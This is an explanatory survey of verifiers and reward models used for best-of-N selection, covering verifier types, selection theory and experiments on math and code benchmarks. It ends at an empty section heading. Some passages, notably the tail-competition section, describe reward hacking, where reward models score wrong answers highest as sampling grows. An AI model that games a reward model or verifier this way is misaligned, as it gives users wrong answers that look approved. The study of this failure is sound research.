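# Comparing verifiers and reward models for best-of-N selection: size, supervision, reasoning length and tools

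## How best-of-N selection works and what kinds of verifier there are

Best-of-N selection is a way to get more correct answers out of a language model without changing the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a set of probabilities, so it produces different solutions when given the same question many times, some right and some wrong. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N candidate solutions, a second model scores each one, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score.

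The generator is the model that writes the candidates, and the verifier is the model that scores them without seeing the reference answer. A reward model is a verifier trained to give scores, which can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In mathematics, training a verifier to score candidates goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021).

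Best-of-N selection is still used mainly in mathematics and programming, because a finished solution there is usually clearly right or wrong. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a rise from 23.5% to 33.0% on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, when a verifier chose among several attempted fixes. In *MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026), one model writes many proofs, checks and repairs them, and selects one through a tournament. The system scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal among human contestants, though the repairs contributed to that score as well as the selection. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

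A single score per candidate suits tasks where an answer can be partly right less well than it suits code or arithmetic. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) makes this point about many tasks that combine images and text.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 14 pencils away and divides the rest equally between 2 classes, so each class gets (60 − 14) / 2 = 23 pencils. The generator writes eight solutions to this problem, and a verifier scores each between 0 and 1.

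| Candidate | Final answer | What the solution does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | forgets to divide by 2 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 23 | correct | 0.80 |
| 3 | 46 | forgets to divide by 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 16 | divides before subtracting: 60 / 2 − 14 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 46 | forgets to divide by 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 23 | correct | 0.75 |
| 7 | 46 | forgets to divide by 2 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 53 | halves only the 14: 60 − 7 | 0.10 |

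Majority voting, which many papers call self-consistency, uses no verifier and returns the most frequent final answer among the candidates. Here that is 46, with four of the eight votes. Best-of-8 selection returns candidate 4, whose answer is 16. Both answers are wrong. Majority voting fails because the generator makes one mistake more often than it gets the problem right, and best-of-8 fails because the verifier scores a tidy solution too highly when it does the operations in the wrong order. Two of the eight candidates are correct, and best-of-8 would have returned candidate 2 if candidate 4 had scored 0.70.

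Score-weighted voting combines the two methods. It adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. The total is 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.25 for 46, 0.91 for 16, and 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55 for 23, so weighted voting returns 23, the correct answer. If a verifier gave every candidate the same score, weighted voting would be the same as majority voting. Cobbe and colleagues tried a related method in which only the highest-scoring candidates vote. With 100 samples, it worked best with three to five voters. In the pencil problem, the top three candidates would vote 16, 23 and 23, so 23 would win again.

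Weighting votes does not always help. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found that it gave no noticeable improvement over choosing the solution that the paper's best reward model scored highest. Any form of voting also needs final answers that can match, so it doesn't work for proofs or most software patches.

Selection accuracy is the share of problems in a test set on which the selected candidate is correct. Oracle accuracy is the share with at least one correct candidate among the N. Papers also call this pass@N, test@N or coverage. For example, a test set might have 100 problems with eight candidates each. On 10 problems every candidate is wrong, on 40 every candidate is right, and the other 50 have a mixture, so oracle accuracy is 90%. If the verifier picks a correct candidate on 30 of the mixed problems, selection accuracy is 70%. If the majority vote is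 right on 20 of them, majority voting gets 60%.

Selectors can differ in accuracy only on the mixed problems, and some papers report results on those alone. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports an error of 3.1% with a verifier and 24.7% with majority voting on the mixed problems in Countdown, a set of puzzles that ask for a target number to be made from a few given ones. Measured this way, the hypothetical verifier above would have a selection accuracy of 60% instead of 70%, and its lead over majority voting would be 20 points instead of 10, so results on mixed problems should not be compared directly with results on all problems.

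### Why the choice of verifier matters

A selector can return only what the generator has sampled, so no verifier can exceed oracle accuracy. Picking at random gives the generator's own accuracy, which is 25% on the pencil problem. A system's accuracy between these two levels depends on the verifier, and a verifier that gives higher scores to the wrong kind of solution can do worse than a random pick.

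*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how grader errors affect best-of-N selection, using 512 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K and a fixed set of 32 solutions to each. With a perfect grader, best-of-32 accuracy was 77.2%, equal to the oracle accuracy. When 10% of the grader's verdicts were flipped at random, accuracy fell to 53.1%. It was 28.7% with 30% flipped and 21.1% with 50% flipped, no better than not selecting at all.

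The fall is steep because wrong candidates often outnumber right ones. If 3 of 32 candidates are correct, a grader that errs one time in ten accepts on average 2.7 correct candidates and 2.9 incorrect ones, so a pick from those is correct about half the time. A grader that checked only the format of a solution was just as useless (21.3%), although it measured something real. Lightman and colleagues make the general point that a system that searches with a reward model is "only as reliable as the reward model itself".

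### Four types of verifier

Trained verifiers fall into four types, based on their training labels and their output. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether the final answer is correct, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from whether each step is correct. Either kind can be discriminative, reading a candidate once and outputting a number, or generative, writing out its checking in words and then giving a verdict. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained all four types under a common protocol and formally define each in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*.

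| Type | Training labels | Output | How it becomes one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | final answer right or wrong | probability that the solution is correct | the value at the last token |
| Discriminative PRM | each step right or wrong, up to the first error | one probability per step | product or minimum over the steps |
| Generative ORM | written checks whose verdict agrees with the final-answer label | a written check ending in "Yes" or "No" | probability of "Yes", averaged over several checks |
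| Generative PRM | written checks whose step verdicts agree with the step labels | a verdict on each step, then "Yes" or "No" | probability of the final "Yes", averaged over several checks |

Outcome labels are easy to get because a program can compare a candidate's final answer with the reference answer. However, they mark a solution with faulty reasoning as correct if its final answer is right. A solution to the pencil problem with two errors that cancelled out would still reach 23, and the ORM would be trained to treat it as correct. Most studies also compute selection accuracy from final answers, so they count such solutions as correct too.

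To train a discriminative ORM, researchers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a number s between 0 and 1, and adjust the model to reduce the loss −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. Lightman and colleagues, following the design of Cobbe and colleagues, had their ORM make a prediction after every token, with the same target throughout the solution, and used the prediction at the last token as the score. This is still an outcome model rather than a process model, even though it outputs a number at every token, because every target comes from the final answer.

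A discriminative PRM needs step labels, which can come from human annotators, another language model, or rollouts. With rollouts, a model continues the solution many times from a given step, and researchers count how often it reaches the right answer. The labels usually stop at the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues chose this cut-off to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. With it, step labels add no information for a correct solution, and for an incorrect one they add only the location of the first mistake.

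The PRM then gives one probability per step, and these must be combined into one score per candidate for best-of-N selection. The product of the step probabilities estimates the chance that every step is correct, but it penalizes long solutions. Four steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.81, while twelve steps at 0.96 each have a product of only 0.61, even though each step is slightly more likely to be correct. The minimum, which scores a solution by its weakest step, favors the longer solution (0.96 against 0.95). In practice, the choice of rule has mattered little. Lightman and colleagues tested product and minimum, each with two ways of counting steps that annotators had marked neutral, and accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2%. Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences among minimum, average, product and last-step scoring.

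Training a generative ORM requires correct written checks, but no ready-made collection of them exists. Researchers usually have a language model write checks of many candidates and keep only the checks whose verdict matches the known label, which Lee and colleagues call consensus filtering. The verifier learns to write such checks, each ending with a "Yes" or "No" on whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" at that point, p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), which separates a confident acceptance from a doubtful one. Because any single check may contain a mistake, the verifier writes several and averages the probabilities. Lee and colleagues used 10 or 16 checks per candidate, and Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, used 32. *Generative Verifiers* calls this averaging "majority voting", but it is different from a majority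 vote over the candidates' answers.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the difference in form. A man cancels a 60-dollar cable package and takes one streaming service at 10 dollars a month plus two more that cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off the pair. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16, and concludes that he saves 42 dollars. A discriminative verifier scored it 0.999. The generative verifier recomputed the price of the pair in its written check, found the error, and gave an average score of 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often this happens. They also trained a version that answers "Yes" or "No" without a written check. They count it as generative, but it reads the candidate once and gives one number, so in use it behaves like a discriminative verifier.

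A generative PRM writes a verdict on each step and stops at the first one it marks incorrect. It then gives a final "Yes" if every step is marked correct and "No" otherwise. Consensus filtering is stricter here because a check enters the training data only if its step verdicts match the labels up to the first error. At test time, the score is again the average probability of the final "Yes". There is no need to multiply step scores or take their minimum, because the final answer already combines the step verdicts.

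The table leaves out some verifiers. A general language model can be prompted to judge candidates without being trained as a verifier. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes pairwise verifiers, which read two candidates together and pick the better one, so ranking a larger set takes repeated comparisons.

The names vary across papers. Lambert notes that some authors apply "outcome reward model" to any verifier that predicts whether a solution is correct, while others reserve it for the per-token design. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* calls the same model a PRM when it scores single actions and an ORM when it scores whole solutions, so in that paper the terms describe how the verifier is used, not what labels it was trained on.

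A verifier that can reason in words may solve the problem itself and then look for the candidate that matches its answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, warns that a lead over majority voting does not by itself show whether a verifier is doing this or judging the candidates. Among five verifiers scoring the same candidates, the weakest gained the most from seeing them. The distinction may not matter to a user who only wants the right answer, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how well a verifier judges other models' work.

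### What the studies vary

Research on verifiers for best-of-N selection mostly concerns four design choices. Size is how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has. Supervision covers whether the training labels concern final answers or steps, and who or what supplied them. Reasoning length is how much a verifier writes before its verdict. Experimenters often cap it with a thinking budget, a maximum number of tokens, and they can also vary how many separate checks to average. Tools let a verifier test a claim by running something. Liu and colleagues give the example of GenPRM, a generative PRM that executes code as part of its check.

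These choices depend on one another. A discriminative verifier generates no text, so it has no reasoning to lengthen and cannot call tools. Replacing it with a generative verifier of the same size therefore changes both the form of the output and the computation per candidate, and either change could explain a gain in selection accuracy.

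## Theory of selection with an imperfect verifier

Theoretical work on best-of-N selection usually treats one problem at a time. It assumes that the generator draws N candidates independently and that each is either correct, with probability p, or incorrect. These assumptions are enough to calculate how often the selected candidate is correct, whether the verifier gives scores or only accepts and rejects.

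### Verifiers that accept or reject

A yes/no verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t, its true positive rate, and an incorrect one with probability f, its false positive rate. A single candidate is therefore correct and accepted with probability pt, and incorrect and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Call the sum of these s, the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate at all. Suppose the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, and returns nothing (a failure) if there are none. The verifier accepts at least one of N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and whichever accepted candidate the system picks is correct with probability pt / s. The accuracy is the product of the two:

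accuracy = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to candidates from several generators. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and accuracy approaches pt / s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

Suppose a generator has accuracy p = 0.3, and a verifier accepts correct answers with probability t = 0.8 and incorrect ones with probability f = 0.2. As the number of candidates grows, selection accuracy approaches pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. It is 0.24 with one candidate, 0.39 with two, 0.54 with four and 0.62 with eight. Oracle accuracy is 0.94 with eight candidates and approaches 1 as more are sampled.

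This verifier accepts 20% of incorrect candidates and rejects 20% of correct ones, but reducing the first kind of error helps more. Halving the false positive rate to 0.1 raises the limit to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 0.77. Halving the rate of missed correct answers, so that t = 0.9, raises it only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and even t = 1 would give only 0.68. The generator can usually produce another correct candidate if the verifier rejects one, but an incorrect candidate that the verifier accepts competes with the correct ones for the final pick, and more sampling adds more of both.

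With three candidates or fewer, the order reverses, and the verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 is slightly ahead of the one with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, because the stricter verifier more often rejects every candidate. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempted fix per issue, discarding fixes that a verifier scored below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

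Asking for several verdicts on each candidate helps only if their errors differ. A majority vote among k verdicts changes both t and f, and it lowers the limit whenever f/t rises. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, drawing one at random for each verdict. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one verdict to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93% to 96%, and selection accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised selection accuracy by 4.8 points at N = 64.

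### False positives on hard problems

Among accepted candidates, the ratio of correct to incorrect is p / (1 − p) times t / f. Only t / f depends on the verifier, and it is 4 in the example. With that verifier, the limit is 0.90 on an easy problem with p = 0.7, but 0.11 at p = 0.03. For accepted answers to be right half the time, t / f has to reach (1 − p) / p, which is about 2.3 at p = 0.3 and 99 at p = 0.01. In the latter case, a verifier with t = 0.8 would need a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

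Hard problems can also benefit the most from heavy sampling, since a correct solution may turn up only once in hundreds of tries. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that oracle accuracy kept rising with the number of samples, while majority voting and selection with a reward model both levelled off before 100 samples.

An accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if it took many attempts to get. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as (1 − p)f / s, where p is the share of all answers that are correct, f is the verifier's false positive rate, and s is the share of all answers it accepts. If a verifier with a 1% false positive rate accepts one answer in 50 on some problem, about half of the answers it accepts there are wrong. When human experts re-marked accepted answers for that study, the wrong share rose with the number of attempts needed to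 get an accepted answer.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this with short programming tasks, using each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine whether programs were correct. A correct program scored 1, an incorrect program that passed the verifier had a negative score, and returning no program scored 0. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for computation. The formula above implies that, on any one problem, an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct at every N. Across a test set, however, the easy problems yield an accepted program early, so later attempts go to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

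The rates t and f also depend on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar compared 17 generators and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a program that passes is still more likely to be wrong if a weak model wrote it. Both can be true because a weak model makes so many more mistakes that more of its passing programs are wrong, even though its mistakes are easier to catch.

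### Graded scores and the ROC curve

Most verifiers give a score, and any threshold turns the scores into yes/no verdicts with a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F. Plotting T against F for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that almost nothing passes, to the top right, where everything passes. The area under the curve is the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect verifier.

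Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that best-of-N accuracy on a given problem depends only on p and this curve. They assume independent candidates, answers that are simply right or wrong, and scores that either take separate values or have a probability density. Their formula is

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) N ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The subtracted part is the probability that an incorrect candidate comes first. Any of the N candidates could be that one, it is incorrect with probability 1 − p, and ψ(F) is the chance that another candidate scores below it, which all N − 1 others must do.

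With two candidates, the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p) × area. The selected candidate is correct if both are correct, or if one is and the verifier ranks it higher. As N grows, ψ(F)^(N−1) approaches 0 except where F is close to 0, so only the bottom-left corner of the curve affects accuracy. Accuracy approaches kp / (kp + 1 − p) if the curve leaves that corner with slope k, and 1 if some correct candidates outscore every incorrect one.

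Two invented yes/no verifiers show how far apart these regions can be. The lenient one has t = 0.80 and f = 0.20, and the strict one has t = 0.65 and f = 0.05. The area under each curve is 0.80, but their starting slopes are 4 and 13. The generator's accuracy is again 0.3, and this time the system picks at random from all the candidates if the verifier accepts none.

| N | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
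|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

A test with two candidates per problem could not distinguish these verifiers. Dorner and colleagues prove a much stronger result. For any verifier whose accuracy has a limit below 1 as N grows, and any number n, there are two other verifiers that match it as closely as one likes for every N up to n, after which one climbs to perfect accuracy and the other falls to zero.

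If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. Best-of-N accuracy then never declines as N grows, so it cannot fall to zero. Even so, accuracy at small N gives no useful upper bound on accuracy at larger N.

To test the formula, Dorner and colleagues sampled and scored 1,000 solutions to each of a few problems, using open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families as generators and verifiers. The predicted accuracies closely matched the simulated ones. However, they estimated each curve from the same solutions they used to simulate selection, so the test checks the mathematics but does not show that accuracy can be forecast from a small sample. On one GSM8K problem, verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 but differed at larger N. Over the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion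 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples but differed with more.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling uses a verifier more efficiently than best-of-N selection. It draws one candidate at a time and returns the first whose score clears a threshold, which takes 1 / (pT + (1 − p)F) candidates on average. With the lenient verifier above, that is 1 / 0.38, or 2.6 candidates, for an accuracy of 0.63. With the same verifier, best-of-3 reaches 0.50 and best-of-8 reaches 0.62. Best-of-N keeps drawing after a good candidate has appeared, whereas rejection sampling stops and can use the draws it saves when early candidates are poor.

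Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates whenever the ROC curve is concave, and that both methods approach the same limit. In their experiments on all of GSM8K and MATH-500, rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, and the gap closed at larger ones. They capped rejection sampling at 25 draws and counted a problem as failed if no candidate passed. Iyengar also found that stopping at the first accepted program on competitive programming problems gave about the same accuracy with 5–25% less computation.

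Best-of-N remains convenient because the amount of compute it uses is known in advance and all candidates can be generated at once. Rejection sampling has an unpredictable running time, and its user can control the amount of compute only indirectly, through the threshold.

### The contest between the highest scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes selection at large N using the distribution of scores. If each candidate is correct with probability p, then about pN of the N candidates are correct and (1 − p)N are incorrect. Selection succeeds if the highest score among the correct candidates exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones. Both maxima rise as N grows, and the higher one eventually comes from the group whose scores have the heavier upper tail, meaning more very high scores.

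The analysis assumes independent candidates and continuous scores, and it uses extreme value theory, which describes the maximum of many random draws. For Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the maximum of m draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). Because the factor multiplying σ grows with m while μ stays fixed, if incorrect answers have a lower mean score but a larger standard deviation than correct ones, their maximum score eventually exceeds that of the correct answers.

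Accuracy rises from N = 1 to N = 2 if a correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one. There are four phases, depending on whether this condition holds and whether a correct or an incorrect answer wins as N grows large. The table's last column gives the share of cases in each phase, based on the means and spreads that Yano and colleagues measured with real reward models.

| From N = 1 to 2 | At very large N | Gaussian condition | Typical curve | Share of cases |
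|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | approaches 1 | correct answers have the higher mean and at least as wide a spread | steady improvement | 18% |
| falls | approaches 1 | correct answers have the lower mean but the wider spread | a dip, then recovery | 1% |
| rises | approaches 0 | correct answers have the higher mean but the narrower spread | a peak, then decline | 71% |
| falls | approaches 0 | correct answers have the lower mean and no wider a spread | steady decline | 10% |

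Yano and colleagues call the peak followed by a decline reward hacking. The two maxima draw level at roughly

N* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. This is an order of magnitude, not the exact N with the best accuracy, and it is very sensitive to the spreads. Suppose correct answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect answers have mean 0. If the incorrect scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, N* is about 7. If it is 1.25, N* is about 3,000, and most experiments would show only the improvement.

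Even in the favorable phases, the failure rate falls slowly as N grows, whereas with a perfect verifier it is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. With Gaussian scores and a wider spread for correct answers, it shrinks roughly as a power of N, with exponent (σc / σw)² − 1. If the spread is 20% wider, the exponent is 0.44, so ten times as many candidates cut failures by a factor of about 2.8, ignoring some slower-changing terms.

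### When accuracy falls in practice

Simulated Gaussian scores reproduced all four phases. To test real scores, Yano and colleagues took 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs from the data published with *Large Language Monkeys* and scored them with six reward models. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, average accuracy rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192, even though accuracy on the problems they class as reward hacking fell from 15.8% to 3.7% over the same range.

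The 71% in the table probably overstates how many problems would show a decline at realistic N. It comes from comparing variances, and a large variance can come from answers with very low scores, which best-of-N never selects. On GSM8K, all six reward models gave incorrect answers scores that were skewed toward the low end. The scores are also only roughly Gaussian. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on one set of MATH solutions, a Gaussian passed a goodness-of-fit test for the scores of correct answers on 45% of problems and for those of incorrect answers on 23%.

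Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) find in *Whether or Where?* that declines are much rarer. They rank the candidates by score and plot the share that is correct at each rank. Best-of-N accuracy can decline only if this share falls at some point as scores rise. At budget N, the pick comes mostly from the top 1/N of scores. At N = 64, about half of all picks come from the top 1%, so a flaw confined to that 1% can greatly affect best-of-N accuracy while hardly changing the verifier's average performance.

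Gui and colleagues model a score as true quality plus an error that is independent of quality, which gives correct and incorrect answers the same spread. How accuracy changes with N then depends on how common extreme errors are. Accuracy rises at every N if errors are Gaussian, but plateaus if they have moderately heavy (Laplace) tails. With still heavier tails, a very high score is almost uninformative, and accuracy drifts back to the generator's own. The Gaussian case seems to contradict the tail-competition result, but the difference comes from the assumption of equal spreads. When they let the error be larger for bad answers, Gaussian scores can take accuracy below that of a random pick.

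Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidates per problem. The top-scoring eighth of candidates was correct less often than the average candidate in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on MBPP+ peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 points by N = 32. These results are averages over problems at N of 32 or less, while Yano and colleagues looked at single problems with up to thousands of candidates, so the findings are compatible. Declines in the average seem uncommon at ordinary budgets, and declines on particular problems at very large budgets more common. Training experiments with larger and smaller verifiers have also measured such declines.

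### Consequences for ranking verifiers

Comparing verifiers at one value of N can give the wrong order for another, as with the lenient and strict verifiers. Average ranking accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, has the same weakness because it determines the result only at N = 2. Low ranking accuracy is still a useful warning sign. In the experiments by Gui and colleagues, it was about as good as a statistic built from the top scores alone at predicting where a cap on N would help.

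Averaging error rates over problems can also hide differences between verifiers. Suppose p = 0.7 on half of a test set and p = 0.1 on the other half. Two yes/no verifiers both have t = 0.8 and an average false positive rate of 0.2. The first has f = 0.2 on every problem, so its accuracy limits on the two halves are 0.90 and 0.31, which average 0.61. The second has f = 0.35 on the easy half and 0.05 on the hard half, so its limits are 0.84 and 0.64, which average 0.74. Iyengar measured the effect on GPQA, where the judges' error rates varied with difficulty. At N = 64, a forecast based on average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points from using nine verdicts instead of one, but the actual gain was 4.8 points.

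The ranking of verifiers can also change with the task. Iyengar compared the language-model judges with Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers. Choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% on MATH-500, against about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than choosing with a single verdict from one judge.

Plotting accuracy against N for each verifier avoids relying on a single point, but accuracy at large N is hard to measure. An answer that the generator produces once in 700 draws appears among 64 candidates about 9% of the time, and if the verifier scores it above everything else, it is selected every time it appears. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) calculated how many answers a reliable curve requires. For 100 questions and every N up to 64, 6,400 answers give an unbiased estimate of each point. Guaranteeing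 the whole curve to within about 3 points, with 95% confidence, took 79,133 answers with their method and would take 192,000 with a standard one. That guarantee covers only N up to 64, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of candidates can rule out a decline at an N larger than the pool.

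## Training experiments that vary the size of generator and verifier

A larger generator or a larger verifier should raise the odds that an accepted candidate is correct, p / (1 − p) times t / f, but the theory doesn't determine which helps more. Two studies trained both models at several sizes on the same kind of school mathematics problem and reached opposite conclusions.

### GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters

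In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, mainly at 6 billion (6B) and 175 billion (175B) parameters. They fine-tuned a generator on worked solutions to the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, stopping after two passes through the data because further passes made the samples too similar and lowered oracle accuracy at 100 samples. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and each solution was labelled correct or incorrect by its final answer. A verifier trained on these labelled solutions for one pass. For each test problem, the verifier chose one of 100 new solutions.

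A fine-tuned 6B generator with no verifier solved 20.6% of the test problems. With a 6B verifier, it slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model that answered once, so adding the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. OpenAI's summary of the work reports 55% for the best system, "nearly twice" the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, which implies that the 175B model alone solved roughly 30%. The systems with verifiers used far more computation per question because they generated and scored 100 solutions.

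Verifiers did not help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues think the verifiers memorized final answers before learning anything general about correct reasoning. The 175B verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6B ones before they began to help.

A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. Because even a much smaller verifier remained effective, Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse cues and do little checking. With 6B models, accuracy rose as the number of candidates per problem increased to 400, then fell. They attributed the drop to incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

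### TinyGSM and the opposite result

*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) trained much smaller models, with 125M, 350M and 1.3B parameters. The generators learned from 12.3 million school math problems with Python solutions, all written by GPT-3.5. The verifiers learned from 48 generated solutions to each of the roughly 7,000 GSM8K training problems. At test time, a verifier chose among 48 candidate solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved.

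| Generator | No verifier (one answer) | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.1 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| 350M | 65.9 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| 1.3B | 68.2 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

The 125M generator with the 1.3B verifier reached 76.1%, while the 1.3B generator with the 125M verifier reached 71.7%. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues conclude that adding parameters to the verifier may help more than adding them to the generator. Their main comparison is between a 7.2-point gain from a larger verifier and a 5.1-point gain from a larger generator used without a verifier.

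The full grid is less one-sided. Increasing the verifier from 125M to 1.3B adds 7.2 to 10.4 points, depending on the generator, with an average of 9.1. The same increase in the generator adds 2.8 to 11.0 points, depending on the verifier, with an average of 6.4. With a 350M verifier, enlarging the generator adds more points than enlarging the verifier does with any generator.

Differences between single cells are also noisy. Replacing the 125M verifier with the 350M one lowered the smallest generator's accuracy by 1.6 points. On SVAMP, a set of 1,000 reworded arithmetic problems, the small generator with the large verifier scored 74.1% and the reverse pairing scored 72.2%, a gap that could easily be chance.

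### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the generators in the two studies gained different amounts from size. Going from 6B to 175B parameters raised GPT-3's accuracy from 20.6% to roughly 30%, which raises the odds of a correct answer from 0.26 to 0.43, a factor of about 1.65. Going from 125M to 1.3B raised the TinyGSM generators' accuracy from 63.1% to 68.2%, which raises the odds by a factor of only 1.25. To match the larger generator, a larger verifier therefore had to raise t / f by about two thirds for GPT-3 and by a quarter for TinyGSM. This estimate is rough because it treats the average over all problems as a single problem. The GPT-3 models also differed more in size, by a factor of 29 instead of 10. For each tenfold increase in size, the GPT-3 odds rose by a factor of about 1.4, which is closer to the TinyGSM figure but still higher.

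Training data may explain why the TinyGSM generators gained so little from increased size. All three sizes were trained on millions of solutions from one teacher, which scores 77.4% on GSM8K, and the last third of that data added only a marginal gain. The small generators had therefore already learned much of what they could from the data. The verifiers had only about 7,000 training problems, and the GPT-3 generators had a similar number. If size helps most when training data is scarce, it would help both models in the GPT-3 experiments but mainly the verifier in TinyGSM. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it by changing the generator's data and repeating the mixed pairings.

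The two studies also differ in what counts as a small verifier. Cobbe and colleagues' small verifier has 6B parameters, almost five times as many as the largest one in TinyGSM. Verifiers of school mathematics might improve quickly up to a few billion parameters and slowly after that, which would produce both findings even if the generators behaved alike.

Whether to enlarge the generator or the verifier depends on which one limits the system, so there is no general rule. In some cases, improving the verifier would help little. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) used a verifier to guide a code model as it wrote test cases, a different procedure from best-of-N selection. A trained verifier did almost as well as a hand-written rule that was always right, and deeper verifiers did no better than a single linear layer. The paper conjectures that the code model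 was the bottleneck.

Selection has much room to improve in formal geometry. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 441 hard problems from a 7B generator. Single samples were correct 24.2% of the time and oracle accuracy was 68.9%, but score-weighted voting with a 7B verifier reached only 38.0%. Selection was particularly poor when the correct answer appeared just once or twice among the 16. A generator that repeated the correct answer more often could therefore help even without raising oracle accuracy.

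A strong model can also use fewer tokens as a verifier than as a generator while reaching the same accuracy. *Variation in Verification* (2025), using 64 samples on 181 mathematics problems, found the same accuracy when GPT-4o verified a 4B model's solutions as when GPT-4o generated the solutions itself. GPT-4o used 193 tokens per prompt as a verifier and 483 as a generator.

### Reward model size under heavy selection

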